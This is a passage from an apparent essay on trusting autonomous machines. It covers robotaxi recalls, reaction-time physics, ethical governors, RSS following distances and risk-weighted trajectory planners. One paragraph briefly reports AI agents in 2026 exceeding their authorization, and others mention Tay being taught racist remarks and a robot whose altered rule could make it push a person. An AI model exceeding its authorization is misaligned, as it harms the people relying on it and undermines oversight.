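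Restrictions also apply across the fleet. In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all four metropolitan areas that had them while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). Passengers in Miami lost freeway rides even though none of the 13 incidents behind the later recall had happened there. This makes sense because the cars run the same software, though it would be an odd way to treat human drivers.

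Shared software also spreads repairs. All the vehicles in the flood recall had an interim update by the day of the incident, whereas when one person learns not to drive into water, other drivers do not learn it too. But an update also makes a fleet's past record, good or bad, less informative, so people have to trust the update. In November 2026, almost a year after Waymo's school-bus recall, federal investigators opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles over the same problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* notes that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. The cars had also returned to freeways and again entered construction zones.

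California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways throughout the country. Kuipers predicted something close to this for robots that cannot meet the responsibilities of a member of society, although Waymo lost access to only one kind of road. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from its cars entering closed lanes. So a low injury rate did not protect the company from the consequences of breaking a rule that other drivers have to follow. Regulators were probably reacting to danger, as a supporter of calibration could argue, since the rule exists to protect road workers. But they reacted to the cars' conduct before it hurt anyone, much as people do when they stop trusting a reckless driver.

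Riders were less easily put off. California's record month came after the flood recall, the freeway suspension and the June recall. The company may have had more cars on the road by then, and some riders may never have heard of the recalls. But a rider can also sensibly get in while believing that every car has the same flaw, because the flaw matters only on a closed freeway or a flooded road. The flood example shows how quickly people can learn that a flaw exists, but whether to ride also depends on how often the flaw matters and how much harm it does.

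### Using an AI assistant without trusting it

AI assistants are even easier to use without much trust. Suppose a chatbot gives correct answers 60 percent of the time, and that using a right answer gains the user 1 while using a wrong one loses her 9. She shouldn't rely on its answers unchecked, because that is worthwhile only if more than 90 percent of them are right. But if she can check each answer for a loss of 0.1 in time and effort, and discard the wrong ones, she gains 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per answer on average. She may use the chatbot all day and still truthfully say in a survey that she doesn't trust it. Growth in the use of assistants is therefore poor evidence that trust in them has grown, unless people have also stopped checking.

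International surveys of attitudes alone can't fill this gap. In late 2023 Inie asked more than 450 people from over 30 countries which AI product in each of eight pairs they would be more likely to trust, and why. One pair was a driverless truck and a driverless overnight bus. The roughly 3,000 written answers are useful evidence of how people reason about trust. But Inie deliberately studied attitudes rather than use, and the products were fictitious, so nobody could have used them. The survey also predates much of the public's experience with chatbots.

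To find out whether trust decides use, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record how much they trust an AI assistant, how much they use it, and how often they check its answers. They would also have to separate people who choose to use an assistant from those whose employers require it, since the second group may not trust it at all.

Assistants share software on a much larger scale than cars do, so one failure can be evidence about millions of conversations. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had exceeded their authorization. People who use a system built on the same model have some reason to consider these cases, but less than a robotaxi passenger has after a flood, because an agent with broad access to other computers can do things that a chatbot in a browser can't. To find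 out whether the disclosures made the public trust AI less, researchers would need to ask people the same questions before and after them.

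## What a moral decision demands of a machine

Waymo's cars lost access to freeways because of decisions such as driving into closed lanes. To prevent such decisions, engineers have to know what a machine needs to make good ones. Kuipers says it must learn, cope with physical and social situations of unlimited complexity, and often decide quickly. He also expects it to explain and justify what it did. These requirements are general, and a regulator or buyer would need tests specific enough for a machine to pass or fail.

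### Less than half a second

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h (31 mph, or 13.9 meters per second) when a child steps into the road 20 meters ahead. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 13.8 meters to stop once the brakes take hold. It travels another 13.9 meters for each second of delay before then. In general, a car with speed v, delay t and braking rate a stops in a distance of vt + v²/(2a).

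| Delay | Distance before braking | Stopping distance | Result for the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 16.6 m | Car stops 3.4 m short |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 20.7 m | Car hits her at 11 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 27.7 m | Car hits her at 37 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 34.6 m | Car hits her at 50 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 27.8 m | 41.6 m | Car hits her at 50 km/h |

With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the car reaches the child before it begins to brake, so another half-second of delay makes no difference to her. The longest delay that spares her is about 0.45 seconds.

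The worst delay matters more than the average. Suppose one car reacts in 0.2 seconds in 99 emergencies out of 100 but takes 2 seconds in the other, perhaps because its computer is overloaded. Its average delay is 0.22 seconds. Another car always takes 0.4 seconds. The second car is slower on average but always stops in time, while the first hits a child at full speed in one emergency out of 100. Engineers should therefore measure the longest delay while the computer is under its heaviest load. Tests show only the longest delay so far, so to guarantee a response within a set time, engineers can make the car brake when that time runs out, even if a slower program is still comparing options.

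The car has to detect the child, choose what to do and reach full braking within those 0.45 seconds. If the sensors and the software that interprets them take 0.25 seconds, and the brakes take 0.15 seconds to reach full force, only 0.05 seconds remain for the choice. A program that took a tenth of a second to make a moral decision would be too slow for this car.

Kuipers concludes that careful analysis of outcomes has to wait until after an emergency. He compares this analysis with decision analysis in medicine, where experts list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities and interview the patient about her values before they calculate anything. But most of the time this takes goes into building the model, which a car's engineers can do years in advance. An emergency leaves a car too little time to work out what matters, but it may leave enough to compare a few maneuvers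 by a standard the car already has.

In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (2020), Kuipers proposes a standard that people could check: in a given situation, a robot should be no more likely than a skilled and alert human to harm someone by accident. He does not demand that accidents never happen. In his lecture slides *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, he points out that a car can't realistically drive slowly enough to make accidental collisions impossible.

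This standard is too easy to meet in some situations. If a skilled driver would take 1.5 seconds to react and hit the child, a car that takes one second and also hits the child passes, even though a car that reacted faster would have stopped. The words "in a given situation" also take the car's speed as given, as Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver in Santa Monica did. A fair test has to cover the car's speed before the emergency as well as its reaction time. At 30 km/h, the same car would have 1.8 seconds to react, instead of 0.45 seconds at 50 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 24 meters to stop from 50 km/h even if it reacts instantly, so only a lower speed could save the child.

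A test also has to count needless stops, or a car could pass the test by braking for every shadow. Kuipers mentions that other drivers rear-ended Google's self-driving cars when the cars stopped at yellow lights. The cars were legally blameless, but he thinks they should have allowed for what the drivers behind them expected.

Speed can itself be dangerous when waiting does no harm. Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* describes automated trading systems whose reactions to unusual market conditions set off further reactions and caused a "flash crash" that lost billions of dollars. An exchange can halt trading while people find out what is happening, but a car that is about to hit a child cannot wait for them to do so.

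### Exceptions and categories

Moral rules have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. Suppose a care robot must not repeat what residents tell it in confidence. If a resident says she has fallen, it should still tell a nurse. If the fall was twenty years ago, it shouldn't, unless perhaps she hit her head and a doctor is now trying to explain her memory loss.

Kuipers pictures each possible situation as a point in a space with a dimension for every feature that might matter. A judgment such as "wrong to tell" covers a region of this space. He compares the region's boundary to a fractal, a shape that, like a coastline, shows more detail the closer one looks. A simple rule approximates this boundary with a straight line, so it is roughly right but always misjudges some situations.

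The number of possible situations also doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Twenty features give about a million combinations, and thirty give about a billion, so nobody can write down an answer for each one or test them all.

The fractal is only a metaphor, and Kuipers offers no measurements to show that moral boundaries are this intricate. Many situations are probably nowhere near a boundary. For example, a robot clearly shouldn't repeat a resident's secrets at dinner. Testers could therefore concentrate on pairs of situations that differ in one important detail, such as a fall today and a fall twenty years ago. A robot that responds the same way to both has missed the detail. Where people disagree about what is right, testers can't mark an answer wrong, but they can check whether the robot asks someone.

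It is harder for a machine to work out what situation it is in. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that autonomous weapons follow the laws of war, which protect non-combatants. That rule is easy to state, but a camera supplies only pixels, and Kuipers doubts that engineers can easily define "non-combatant" or get a machine to learn the category. A man carrying something long may be a fighter or a farmer. A soldier who has surrendered is no longer a lawful target, even though he is still in uniform.

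Small errors in recognition can make a machine do harm even when it follows a good rule. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95 percent of fighters and 95 percent of civilians, and one person in 100 in a town is a fighter. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 fighters, but it would also label 495 of the 9,900 civilians as fighters. About five out of six people labeled as fighters would be civilians, so the system could obey a rule to attack only fighters and still attack mostly civilians. Engineers therefore need to test recognition separately from the rule, using the mix of people that the machine will meet.

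The categories can also contain moral judgments. Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, note that the evaluation of an act may depend on whether the machine represents it as "contacting with force," "hitting" or "assaulting." Engineers can't simply copy how people make these judgments because, according to *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, researchers have no solid model of how people represent norms, bring them to mind or learn them.

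Kuipers wrote in 2018 that neural networks seem to learn useful concepts of their own, but that engineers struggle to make them explicit enough to use in an explanation. Systems that describe images in words have improved greatly since then, but a fluent description of a scene doesn't prove that the machine acted on that description.

### Learning without surprising people

Since nobody can write down every distinction in advance, Kuipers thinks a machine has to learn them from its own experience, from watching others and from what people tell it. Engineers may be able to copy what one robot has learned into another that is similar enough, though how similar is an open question. If a car has learned that it can stop within 20 meters at 50 km/h, copying that into a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² would be dangerous, because the truck needs about 27 meters even with a delay of only 0.2 seconds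 before braking.

People trust a machine partly because they know what it will do. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that people need to know which principles a robot applies, and that it must apply them predictably. They worry that nobody will be able to predict or explain the decisions of a robot that keeps learning. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, some of whom got it to make racist remarks. Another is AlphaGo, whose mistakes and brilliant moves even its developers found hard to explain.

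These examples call for different remedies. Tay changed while the public was using it, so nobody could test beforehand what it would become. AlphaGo finished learning before it played the world champion, but it was still hard to explain. A ban on learning in public would have prevented Tay's failure, but it wouldn't make a system like AlphaGo easier to understand. Alaieri and Vellino also want a robot to apply its principles deterministically, so that the same input always leads to the same decision. Determinism isn't enough either, because a fixed program can still surprise people who can't foresee its answer.

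A company could let its machines learn in the laboratory and release a new version only after comparing it with the old one. An average score would be a poor basis for this comparison because it can hide new mistakes. Suppose a care robot's old software handled 950 of 1,000 test situations correctly and the new software handles 970. The update may have corrected 45 mistakes and introduced 25 new ones. A resident who depended on the robot in one of those 25 situations is now worse off and doesn't know it. The company should therefore list every decision that has changed, tell the people affected, and reject any update that gets a critical situation wrong. It also has to keep monitoring the machines after the release, since Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after an update meant to prevent this.

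Some learning after deployment does little harm. A care robot could learn that one resident gets up at seven and another at nine, provided that it can't learn to ignore a refusal. Similarly, a nurse becomes less trustworthy if she starts repeating confidences, but not if she changes her morning routine. Testers could check that this limit holds by trying to teach the robot bad conduct, as users did with Tay.

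### Recorders and explanations

Kuipers wants machines to explain themselves so that people can correct them and learn from them. He says in his slides that an explanation should show which simple model the agent used, which values it put into the model and how it applied the result. For example, a car might pass a line of stopped vehicles outside a school. It could then report that its model allowed for a child stepping out, that it put the chance at one in 100,000 and that it set its speed at 17 mph on that basis, so parents could dispute the estimate.

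According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, data from the crash recorders in driverless cars usually showed investigators what went wrong but not why. The engineering organization IEEE (2022) has since published IEEE 7001, a standard that sets levels of transparency an assessor can test.

*IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, describes a 2021 draft of the standard. The draft defines transparency as the honest transfer of information about the causes of a machine's behavior, in a form the recipient can understand. It sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, because these groups need to know different things. The table summarizes the draft's levels for robots.

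| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A timed log of sensor data, commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "What would you do if...?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
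| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

An assessor can check these levels easily, since each requires a feature that the robot either has or lacks. But a robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a care robot with a manual and no recorder would comply. Winfield and colleagues concede that calling a system "compliant" would be misleading without the details, and say the level a machine needs depends on the harm it could do. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, users need only a manual and an interactive guide, because the robot does few things and signals them with lights and sounds.

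For someone deciding whether to trust a robot, level 4 is the most useful, because before she has to depend on the robot, she can ask what it would do if she fell. The answer has to be true, and testers can check it by staging a fall. They can also check the explanations a robot gives after it acts. If the robot says it called a nurse because a resident had fallen, testers can repeat the situation without the fall. If it calls the nurse again, the explanation was false or at least incomplete.

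Even a true explanation may not help people tell good decisions from bad ones. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. In the evacuation simulation by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to follow a robot, which helps only when the robot is right.

To show that, researchers would have to look at people's responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Suppose a machine gives 80 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones, and people accept 75 percent of each kind. If explanations raise both figures to 90 percent, people accept 12 more correct recommendations and three more wrong ones. They trust the machine more but are no better at noticing its mistakes, so what Lee and See call resolution hasn't improved.

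### Conflicts, and the case for traceable decisions

A machine can act quickly in an emergency and explain itself afterward, but it has to record its reasons at the time. Kuipers's slides draw on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that people judge by quick intuition and justify the judgment later. A machine that worked this way could give a persuasive justification unrelated to the cause of its action.

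Coping with complexity makes the other requirements harder to meet. Making fine distinctions can take more time than a car has, and a machine that relies on thousands of examples can't explain a decision as briefly as one that follows a rule. Transparency also conflicts with privacy and security. A log that shows why a care robot called a nurse may contain what the resident said in confidence, and the resident's daughter might learn it just by asking the robot why it called. Details of how a robot works can also help someone attack it.

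Scheutz and Arnold prioritize explanation over complexity when the two conflict. They call for "a computationally explicit, trackable means of decision-making." In their proposal, a norm specifies whether an action or a state of affairs is obligatory or permissible in a certain context. They think such norms are most useful when a robot has too little time or information to calculate outcomes.

Scheutz and Arnold give the example of a resident in severe pain who asks a robot for her painkiller a few hours early. Her doctor has said that an early dose wouldn't hurt her but has not authorized one, and is away for two hours. The robot must not dispense medicine without authorization, which is a norm about an action. It must also keep the resident out of extreme distress, which is a norm about a state, so the robot may satisfy it by any permitted means, such as comforting her. If nothing but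 the medicine would help, the norms conflict and the robot has to rank them. Scheutz and Arnold don't say what the ranking should be, but an investigator could see which ranking the robot used.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, also object to judging a machine by its behavior alone. They consider it insufficient to test whether people can tell a machine's moral answers from a person's, and would rather verify a system whose design shows how it gets from norms to decisions. Their objection also applies to tests with paired situations. A care robot might tell recent falls from old ones only because people sound more upset about recent ones, and then ignore a resident who calmly reports that she has just fallen. Someone who could inspect the robot's reasoning might notice the flaw before she got hurt.

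Kuipers replies that Scheutz and Arnold don't take enough account of how complex the world is, or of how much a machine has to learn before it has concise concepts to reason with. The weapon example supports him. If a traceable system mistook a farmer for a fighter, its log would show correct reasoning from a false premise. But investigators could at least tell from the log that they needed to fix the recognition rather than the rule, which they could hardly learn from a system that turned pixels directly into actions.

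The two sides are closer than they appear in this exchange. Kuipers wants explanations too, and Scheutz and Arnold accept that robots may need a good deal of machine learning. Arnold and Scheutz (2022) later wrote in *Extended Norms* that neither statistical learning nor explicit norms might be sufficient where robots work with people. A regulator could reasonably ask for both measured error rates for recognition and a traceable record of everything the machine did with what it recognized.

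### What the reliance view would keep

Someone who thinks people can rely on machines but not trust them would keep the speed requirement, since it concerns brakes and computers as much as morals. They would also keep the tests of recognition, because a car that can't recognize a child is defective, but they would leave disputed moral questions to people whenever there is time to ask. They could accept learning through tested updates from a company that takes responsibility for them, but would object to a machine that kept revising its moral conduct while people were depending on it.

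Alaieri and Vellino suggest that a machine that has learned its rules from experience bears more of the responsibility for its mistakes. Tay is a poor example for their claim, because Microsoft decided to let strangers teach it, and only Microsoft could change that or shut it down.

Supporters of the reliance view would also keep recorders, logs and certifiers' documents, because these help establish what the company did wrong. They would be warier of a robot that justifies itself aloud, since a resident might conclude that the robot can answer for its conduct. They would add a requirement about who controls the evidence, because a log of the machine's reasons is of little use to an injured person if the company can refuse to hand it over. The IEEE Standards Association says that in many cases investigators received data from crash recorders through voluntary sharing.

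## Rules and predicted consequences as checks on action

A car with a few hundredths of a second to choose can still act on a moral judgment if its engineers made that judgment months earlier. They can list what the machine must never do and have it check every action against the list, or they can decide how bad each kind of outcome is and have the machine predict the outcomes of its actions.

### A filter between the decision and the weapon

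Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech designed a check of the first kind for armed drones. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. When the drone's ordinary software proposes an attack, the governor can block it or change how the drone carries it out.

The governor first turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark." It compares these with prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and any violation blocks the attack. Otherwise, it looks for an order that requires an attack, and blocks the attack if it finds none. Finally, it searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to bystanders and buildings, and the drone doesn't fire if no combination qualifies.

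In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack. It relied on a table of invented values, supplied by its designers, that set how much collateral damage each level of military importance would justify. The governor applied the table correctly, so anyone who thinks the attack was wrong has to object to the table.

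Arkin's team assumed that the drone could tell fighters from civilians, which is the hard part. The design also needs a harmless default action. A drone that holds its fire usually leaves bystanders no worse off, but a car at 50 km/h has no such default, because braking, swerving and carrying on can each hurt somebody.

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department intended to use his design. In an interview with Robohub, he mentioned a version for health care called the "intervening" ethical governor. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the ethical governor to robots that handle objects and aims to combine learned perception with explicit rules that people can read.

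### How far behind to drive

The best-known rules for self-driving cars are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the car-technology company Mobileye proposed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases five rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

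To apply the first rule, a car needs to know how much room to leave. Suppose it is traveling at speed v behind a car with speed u. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the leading car suddenly brakes at a rate f. The car behind takes time t to respond, accelerates at a rate a until then, and afterwards brakes at only b. The minimum gap is:

d = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2f)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. In an example with two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before braking, and is then guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s² or more. The leading car may brake at 8 m/s².

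- During the response time, the following car covers 10 meters at its original speed and another 0.25 meters because it is accelerating.
- It is then traveling at 21 m/s and needs 21²/8 = 55.1 meters to stop.
- The leading car needs 20²/16 = 25 meters to stop.

The gap must therefore be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 meters. If it shrinks below that, the following car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one ahead, provided the leading car doesn't brake harder than 8 m/s² or reverse.

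The check is also fast because a car calculates a separate limit for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest, without considering every combination of what the others might do.

### The moral choices in four numbers

Each number in the formula is an assumption about how people and cars behave. The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how many cars could use a lane in an hour if every car were 5 meters long, drove at 20 m/s and kept exactly the minimum gap.

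| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 1,587 |
| Leading car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 32.0 m | 1,944 |
| Leading car could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,023 |
| Following car can always brake at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,667 |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | 1,171 |

Assuming that leading cars never brake harder than 6 m/s² lets about 350 more cars through every hour. But if a leading car brakes at 8 m/s² and the car behind does the worst that the rule permits, it hits the stopped car at 29 km/h, despite having responded properly by the standards of RSS. Whoever chooses the assumed braking limit therefore decides how to balance some people's travel time against other people's injuries, and influences who gets blamed.

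Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to set the values. They reject the assumption that a car ahead could stop instantly, because designing for that would prevent normal traffic flow. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and describes the line between the two as dependent on what a society accepts.

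The values also have to change with conditions. If a car keeps a 22-meter gap because it can brake at 6 m/s², but a wet road limits it to 4 m/s², it is about 18 meters too close. The rule about limited visibility requires someone to decide how fast a hidden child might run out from between parked cars. If the assumed speed is too low, a car could follow the rule on a street like the one in Santa Monica and still hit the child.

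RSS is designed to ensure that a car won't cause accidents, which requires an agreed definition of what causing one means. It can't guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane with vehicles on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The only way to rule this out would be to keep the car parked.

### A robot that couldn't choose

A robot can also check an action by predicting its consequences. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot that simulates its possible next actions before it acts. They call the part that runs these simulations a consequence engine. They illustrate the idea with a robot and a person near a hole in the ground, and rate the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

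| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into her at low speed, which keeps her out of the hole.

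The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. In half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to test about 30 actions, each 10 seconds ahead. This was fast enough for slow robots in a small arena, but not for the car that had to respond to a child within 0.45 seconds.

A second robot played the person in the experiments, and the hole existed only in software. On its own, the first robot always avoided the hole. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first one always intercepted it and made it turn away. In the last set of trials, two other robots headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the first robot saved both of them in three, only one in 16 and neither in 14.

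In one of the failures, the robot detected danger to both of the other robots, which stood in for humans, 5.7 seconds after the start. At 7.6 seconds it was still undecided, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes a run like this as "dithering".

The robot failed to act in time even though it finished each calculation on schedule. After detecting the danger, it could run the consequence engine about nine more times before it was too late to act, but the results never favored one robot over the other. The successful rescues happened because the robots didn't start in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moments, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first. A faster computer wouldn't necessarily have helped, because with more frequent updates the engine might have detected both dangers almost together, leaving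 the robot stuck more often.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought it needed an ethical justification, not just an engineering one. That concern is reasonable if the rule would favor one kind of person over another. But hardly anyone would defend letting two people fall into a hole because their claims to rescue are equal. A random choice would treat them equally and give the robot time to reach one of them. Engineers can therefore require a machine to commit to a choice by a certain time without first settling every question about whom it should save.

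These experiments tested decision-making and did most of the perception for the robot. A tracking system in the laboratory gave it everyone's position, its map included the hole from the start, and the simulations ran on a laptop. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots any moral principles. Winfield chose a consequentialist principle partly for practical reasons. He explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues.

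The mechanism would also work without that principle, even with a bad one in its place. In another piece for Robohub, Winfield explains that the engine only rules out "bad" actions, and that "bad" can mean unsafe, unethical or against a standard. If someone changed the rule so that the robot chose the outcome most dangerous to the person, the same simulations would help it push her in. Anyone who depends on such a robot therefore needs to know who can change its rule.

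### Dividing risk among road users

A car often shifts small risks from one person to another, for example by moving away from a cyclist and closer to oncoming traffic. It rarely has to choose which of two people to save. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that takes these shifts in risk into account.

At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and calculates everyone's risk on each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users may go. The planner estimates harm from American crash records, based on the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the area of impact, and it ignores age and sex.

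Mass makes a large difference. If a 1,500-kg car collides at a closing speed of 10 m/s with a cyclist who weighs 90 kg including her bicycle, the planner's formula gives a speed change of 9.4 m/s for the cyclist and 0.6 m/s for the car. The planner also uses a separate harm model for people who are not enclosed in a vehicle.

It then applies five principles:

- Maximum acceptable risk excludes any path above a fixed limit, unless every available path is above it.
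- The Bayes principle favors the path with the lowest average risk.
- The equality principle favors paths on which people's risks differ least.
- The maximin principle favors the path on which the worst possible harm is smallest, however unlikely that harm is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

The planner adds up the results of the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, each with its own weight. It then subtracts the discount for responsibility, which has the same weight as the Bayes principle. Normally it also counts travel time and comfort, but if no path meets its requirements, it counts only risk.

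The principles can conflict. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist, and only the cyclist and the car's passenger are at risk. The car can pass close to the cyclist, swing out toward an oncoming truck, or wait.

| | Pass close | Swing out | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.1% × 0.3 = 0.0003 |
| Passenger's risk | 2% × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.004 | 0 |
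| Average risk | 0.0055 | 0.0025 | 0.00015 |
| Difference in risk | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Waiting is best on every measure of risk, so the only reason not to wait is impatience. A limit of 0.002 on anyone's risk would rule out passing, because both ways of passing exceed it. If the limit were 0.02, the car might pass. Swinging out would then be better by the Bayes and equality principles, but passing close would be better by maximin.

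Geisslinger and colleagues reduce the influence of very unlikely harms by raising the worst harm to a power of 1 or more. With equal weights and a power of 20, passing close scores 0.0145 and swinging out scores 0.0170, so the planner passes close. With a power of 30, swinging out scores 0.0067 and becomes the better choice. The exponent therefore determines whether the cyclist or the passenger bears most of the risk, and few members of the public would notice it in a specification.

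The responsibility principle is the hardest to defend. It could discourage adults from stepping in front of cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. But a child who runs into the road may also be breaking a rule, and if the planner ignores age here too, it would discount her risk as it would an adult's. Most people expect drivers to take more care around children because children make such mistakes. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the discount reach 100 percent, and they leave its size to later research. They also admit that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

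### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. The "selfish" planner minimized only the car's own risk, and the standard planner ignored risk. The researchers gave equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

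The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users under the two planners. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk similar to that under the selfish planner and clearly lowered the risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This is encouraging, but the ethical planner was minimizing the same risk estimates that the researchers used to judge it. The harm done in simulated crashes is a more independent test. In those crashes, the ethical planner caused about as much harm as the selfish one to pedestrians and cyclists, the people it was most supposed to help. The researchers point to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model as reasons.

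In the Technical University of Munich's press release *Autonomous driving* (2023), Geisslinger said that the software chooses among thousands of possible behaviors in a fraction of a second. The only detailed figure comes from the program's code page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor, or roughly 14 minutes of one thread's time per scenario. If a scenario had 100 planning steps, each would take more than eight seconds. That time includes running the simulation and saving the results, and a version for a real car could be much faster, so the figure neither refutes Geisslinger's claim nor shows that the planner could meet a car's deadlines. At the time of the press release, the university had tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle.

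### Later planners

Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own information. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the same maneuver can look different to other people. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have calculated that it has enough room, but the other driver doesn't know it is there.

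In simulations of 683 scenarios, a car minimized its own risk, the risk as others would see it, or an average of the two. The car that used the average took on 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk than the self-interested car and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The purely altruistic car produced the highest total risk because it endangered itself so much. A planner that always puts other people first may therefore not make the road safer overall.

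The averaging car also merged boldly when other drivers could predict what it would do and held back when they couldn't, much as a considerate human driver does. But the researchers chose by hand how uncertain the other drivers were, and those drivers didn't respond to the car, so the experiment can't show whether people would find it considerate.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) examines how to measure the risk of a car's possible paths. A path with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision is acceptable if the rule sets that as the limit, but may be the worst option if the rule considers only the worst possible outcome. The paper concludes that no path is best under every measure, but its proposed method still lets a company explain to a regulator why the car chose a particular path.

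*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) scores a car's behavior from 0 to 1 for how well it satisfies policymakers, drivers and vulnerable road users, and tests this method on an overtaking maneuver. The separate scores make it easier to see whose interests a maneuver neglects, but someone still has to decide how much each score counts.

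Computing speed may be less of an obstacle than these choices. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) reports that its planner runs fast enough for real-time driving. It also examines how changing the maximum allowable risk alters the car's driving style, which passengers and pedestrians could notice even if they didn't know about the setting.

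### What a proof covers

Engineers can test such designs on the road, but rare failures take a long time to appear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers cause a fatal accident about once in a million hours, which is 30 million miles at 30 mph. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident, so a convincing test would take about three times as long. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take tens of billions of miles, and testing would have to start again whenever the car's planning software changed. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 1 percent of 30 billion.

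Formal verification replaces some of this testing with mathematical proof. Engineers write a precise model of the system and a property it should have, such as never hitting the car ahead, then use software to prove that the property holds in every situation the model allows. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that cars that follow the RSS rules won't collide when they move along a lane. It also converts the model into program code in a way that preserves the proof. The proof doesn't cover sideways movement.

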